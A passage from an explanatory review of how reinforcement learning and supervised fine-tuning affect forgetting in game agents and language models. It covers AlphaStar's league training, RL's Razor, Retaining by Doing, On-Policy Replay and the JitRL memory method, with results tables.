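| Half current, half harder past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

Training only against the current version produced a strong agent that typically still lost to some earlier version of itself. Training equally against all past versions mostly prevented this, but the agent learned so slowly that, based on their ratings, the first agent would beat it in about 90% of games. An even mix of the two methods produced the highest rating and the best record against past versions. CLEAR's equal mixture of new and replayed data had a similar advantage.

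Past versions may share a weakness that none of them can exploit, so the full system also trained agents to find weaknesses. Main exploiters played only against the current main agents, and league exploiters played against all past versions. Both types periodically returned to their starting weights, which encouraged variety. In the smaller experiment, main exploiters raised the main agent's rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and league exploiters raised it further to 1,824.

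The full league trained 12 agents for 44 days and stored almost 900 versions of them. The final agents ranked above 99.8% of human players. They played under anonymous accounts, so these games didn't test whether an opponent could learn to exploit an agent by playing it repeatedly.

AlphaStar also started by imitating human players, and its reinforcement learning penalised it for moving away from that starting policy. The penalty was meant to keep a wide range of human strategies in use during training, and adding it raised AlphaStar's rating from 1,020 to 1,400 in the smaller experiment. How far a model moves from its starting policy is also central to recent research on forgetting in language models.

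### Fresh responses to a narrow set of prompts

A language model is a policy whose state is the text so far and whose action is the next piece of text. Developers often adapt a trained model to a new task by supervised fine-tuning, which trains it to imitate responses from people or another model. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses, and training makes those with higher scores more likely. GRPO, a common method, compares the scores of several responses to the same prompt.

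The two kinds of staleness are easy to tell apart here. The current model's responses reflect its current policy, but the prompts may all come from the newest task, in which case the model gets no practice at its older abilities. Its old knowledge usually hasn't become wrong, since learning chemistry doesn't change the rules of arithmetic. Losing an older ability is therefore interference, as in the parking experiment, rather than a justified response to a changed world.

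### RL's Razor

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a three-billion-parameter model on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, using either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. They then tested it on unrelated benchmarks of general ability. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between new-task performance and general ability. At the same performance on the new task, reinforcement learning left the older abilities almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning substantially reduced them. They found the same pattern with a robot-control model.

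They explain this by how far each method moves the model's outputs on the new task. Their measure is the average KL divergence between the starting model $\pi_0$ and the fine-tuned model $\pi$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{new task}}\left[\sum_y \pi_0(y|x)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(y|x)}{\pi(y|x)}\right]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is a possible response, and the part in brackets has the same form as CLEAR's policy-cloning loss.

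Many policies can solve the same task, and some are much further from the starting model than others. Shenfeld and colleagues showed this with a small network that labels pictures of digits, where any even label counts as correct for an even digit. The table gives a calculated example for a picture of an even digit.

| Policy | Label 0 | Each other even label | Each odd label | Correct | KL divergence |
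|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 18% | 18% | 2% | 90% | 0 |
| Keeps the balance of even labels | 19.8% | 19.8% | 0.2% | 99% | 0.14 |
| Nearly always answers 0 | 98.6% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 99% | 3.66 |

Both fine-tuned policies are right 99% of the time, but the one that nearly always answers 0 has moved about 25 times as far by this measure. Reinforcement learning tends to find the closer policy because it rewards all the correct labels the model already produces. Supervised fine-tuning moves the model towards whichever labels the designer supplied, which in one test were 0 for every even digit.

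The network had also learned to recognise pictures of clothing, and Shenfeld and colleagues measured forgetting by how much of that skill it lost. KL divergence on the digits predicted this loss with an $R^2$ of 0.96, where 1 would be a perfect fit. The change in the network's weights predicted it much less well, with an $R^2$ of only 0.58 even when they weighted each change by its estimated importance, as EWC does. For the language models, KL divergence predicted forgetting with an $R^2$ of 0.71.

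In another test, supervised training on the correct labels closest to the starting model's own outputs caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning's advantage therefore comes from which solution the model learns, and supervised training can have it too if the designer can find suitable responses. These could be calculated when there were only ten possible digit labels, but finding them is much harder for long text.

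Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, under simplifying assumptions, reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards converges to the correct policy closest to the starting policy. But the proof uses KL divergence in the opposite direction from the formula above, and its assumptions don't generally hold for neural networks. They also don't have a full explanation of why a policy's movement on a new task should damage unrelated skills.

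### Retaining by Doing

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) also found less forgetting with reinforcement learning, and tested which part of the method was responsible. They trained models from two families on instruction following, general knowledge (MMLU) or an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown. The table shows the gain on the new task and the average drop on other tasks, in percentage points. A negative drop is an improvement. REINFORCE is a simpler reinforcement learning method than GRPO.

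| Model and new task | Supervised, gain / drop | REINFORCE, gain / drop | GRPO, gain / drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instructions | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, knowledge | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, arithmetic | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instructions | 24.2 / 5.6 | 5.7 / 2.9 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, knowledge | 9.4 / 14.6 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
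| Qwen 7B, arithmetic | 10.4 / 29.2 | 11.9 / −0.1 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

GRPO normally includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, but removing it made little difference except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. Models trained with REINFORCE, which lacks GRPO's comparison between responses, also forgot little, although they usually learned less. Chen, Razin and colleagues therefore attribute the limited forgetting to training on responses from the current model.

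Supervised training on correct responses from the starting model still caused severe forgetting. With new responses generated at the start of each pass through the data, forgetting was mild or absent, and the model learned the new task at least about as well as with ordinary supervised training. Slightly outdated responses therefore seem to be good enough, and they take less compute than generating new ones at every step.

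The benefit has limits. In a simple simulation, a model trained with reinforcement learning began to forget when the new task required outputs far from any it already produced.

The study also casts doubt on KL divergence as a general measure of forgetting. Across all models and tasks, its correlation with forgetting was only 0.52. A one-billion-parameter Llama model trained on arithmetic with GRPO had a divergence of 70.6 and forgot nothing. The same model trained on MMLU with its own initial responses had a divergence of 39.3 but dropped by 34.6 points. Within each task, GRPO still had the smallest divergence and the least forgetting. KL divergence may help compare reinforcement learning with supervised training on one task, but a given value doesn't indicate the same amount of forgetting across tasks.

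### The reply on supervised fine-tuning

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, argue that poorly chosen settings caused much of the reported forgetting. They reran four comparisons from *Retaining by Doing*, then changed only the learning rate and batch size of the supervised training. The table again shows gain and drop in percentage points.

| Model and new task | Supervised, earlier settings | Supervised, new settings | GRPO |
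|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, knowledge | 9.3 / 33.0 | 12.1 / −0.6 | 12.0 / 1.2 |
| Llama 8B, instructions | 22.6 / 25.9 | 18.2 / 1.6 | 21.4 / 2.0 |
| Llama 1B, knowledge | 4.3 / 24.0 | 6.2 / 2.7 | 8.7 / 0.1 |
| Llama 1B, instructions | 26.3 / 20.8 | 24.6 / 3.9 | 21.6 / 0.3 |

For the 8B model on MMLU, cutting the learning rate to a fifth and the batch size from 128 to 16 removed the forgetting and also improved performance on the new task. The smaller batch size meant eight times as many updates.

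Chen, Razin and colleagues had tried a lower learning rate in one comparison, but the model learned too little. Joshi and colleagues think developers often choose settings by performance on the new task alone, which can greatly weaken the model's older abilities for a tiny gain on the new task. On the chemistry questions, choosing this way raised the supervised model's score by 2.2 points and lowered its score on other tasks by 7.1 points.

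Most of the study compares supervised training with self-distillation, another method that uses the model's own responses. A copy of the model, given a correct example, acts as a teacher, and the model learns to match the teacher's predictions as it writes its own response. With settings chosen for both learning and retention, the two methods did about equally well on chemistry and tool use. On questions from the US bar exam, self-distillation gained 26.7 points and lost 5.4 on other tasks, while supervised training gained 23.3 and lost 9.9. With the loss limited to 3 points, self-distillation could gain 18.5 points and supervised training only 7.3. Self-distillation also worked over a wider range of learning rates.

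Supervised fine-tuning therefore doesn't inevitably cause severe forgetting, and a model can avoid it without training on its own responses, as the digit experiment in *RL's Razor* had already shown. Training on a model's own responses still seems to make forgetting easier to avoid, though. In the four reruns, GRPO lost at most 2 points without the search for better settings that supervised training needed, and it kept a clear advantage in retention on the 1B model.

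The conflict with *RL's Razor* is harder to resolve, because that study also tried many learning rates and batch sizes. It found that supervised training on chemistry questions caused substantial forgetting in Qwen models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Joshi and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on the same kind of questions and raised its accuracy from 34% to 69%, while its scores on other tasks fell by only 1.4 points on average. Differences in the training responses or in the tests of older abilities may explain the conflicting results.

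Joshi and colleagues also found that performance fell most on tasks requiring a written answer. At the highest learning rate, it fell by 20 to 49 points on these tasks, compared with 3 to 8 points on multiple-choice tests. The model may therefore retain much of the knowledge but be worse at using it, much as Nijjer's world model retained a task that the actor had forgotten.

Checking older abilities doesn't have to take much compute. Three benchmarks were enough to choose the same settings as the full set of nine categories. A simple search also reduced the number of settings to test from 21 to four. It found the settings with the highest gain minus forgetting on two of the three tasks and came within 3 points of the best score on the third.

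### On-Policy Replay

Good settings limit the damage, but they don't give the model any practice at old tasks. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning*, propose rerunning old prompts through the newest model:

1. After each task, the current model writes a response to each prompt in a stored set from earlier tasks.
2. A scoring rule ranks the responses, and the method keeps the best ones.
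3. The model trains on these together with the data for the next task, using ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

Unlike CLEAR, which replays old actions, On-Policy Replay replaces old responses with newer ones, so its data cover old tasks but come from a fairly recent policy. The responses still become more off-policy while the model trains on the next task.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues tested this on a sequence of eight tasks, including summarising meetings, completing code and solving number problems. Each task had 5,000 examples, and the replay budget was 1% of the new task's data, or 50 responses. By the last task, this allowed about seven responses for each earlier task. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B, with forgetting again measured as an average drop in score.

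| Method | Final average score | Forgetting, in points |
|---|---|---|
| No replay | 55.0 | 13.9 |
| Replay of the original correct answers | 62.6 | 4.3 |
| Self-distillation | 61.2 | 1.0 |
| On-Policy Replay, scored by the task's own measure | 65.5 | 2.3 |
| On-Policy Replay, scored by the model's confidence | 65.1 | 2.1 |

On-Policy Replay cut forgetting by 42% to 46% compared with ordinary replay across three models. Self-distillation forgot even less, but partly because it learned less. It scored only 28 on summarising meetings, where ordinary replay scored 60, so it had little skill to lose on that task.

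On-Policy Replay's advantage over ordinary replay shrank with a larger budget. At 10%, ordinary replay had a slightly higher final score, 66.1 to 65.9, but its forgetting was 1.4 points, compared with 0.7 for On-Policy Replay. All methods also used the same learning rate and batch size. Given the results of Joshi and colleagues, it is unclear how much of the gap would remain if each method had its own settings.

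Replayed responses need to be good as well as fresh. Replaying the lowest-scoring responses instead of the best ones raised forgetting from 0.7 to 3.5 points, more than replaying the original answers did. Scoring by confidence removes the need for known correct answers, but it can reinforce confident mistakes. On one set of number problems, the model scored 59.6 with confidence-based scoring and 67.7 with the task's own measure.

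This difference would matter more if the correct answers changed. Suppose an old prompt asks about a tax rule that has since been amended. A scoring rule based on the new law could reject the outdated response, while a confidence score would probably keep it. Rerunning an old prompt produces a response from the current policy, but an up-to-date scoring rule is still needed to make that response correct for the current environment.

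### Learning after deployment without changing the weights

A model can also continue learning in use by adding to a memory and leaving its weights alone. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent called JitRL that stores past situations, the actions it took and the returns that followed. In a new situation $s$, it retrieves similar cases and estimates the advantage $\hat A(s,a)$, which is the average return after action $a$ minus the average over all the retrieved cases. It then adjusts the model's score $z$ for each action before choosing:

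$$z'(s,a) = z(s,a) + \beta\,\hat A(s,a)$$

The constant $\beta$ controls how strongly the memory affects the choice. Suppose one action previously returned 0.9 and 0.7, and another returned 0.2. Their advantages are 0.2 and −0.4. If the model originally gave each action a 50% chance and $\beta$ is 1, the first action now has a 65% chance.

Li and colleagues tested this on tasks in realistic websites, with five attempts at each task. The average success rate was about 47%, compared with 36% for the same model without learning and 41% when the model received transcripts of past attempts. Repeating the same task favours the method, because the memory soon contains closely matching cases.

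Freezing the weights keeps the model's existing abilities from being overwritten, but the memory can still become outdated. JitRL's averages weight all retrieved cases equally, regardless of age. For example, an agent might click a button successfully ten times, with a return of 1 each time, before the website moves it. If the agent then clicks the old position five times and gets a return of 0 each time, the average for that action is still 0.67 when all 15 cases are retrieved.
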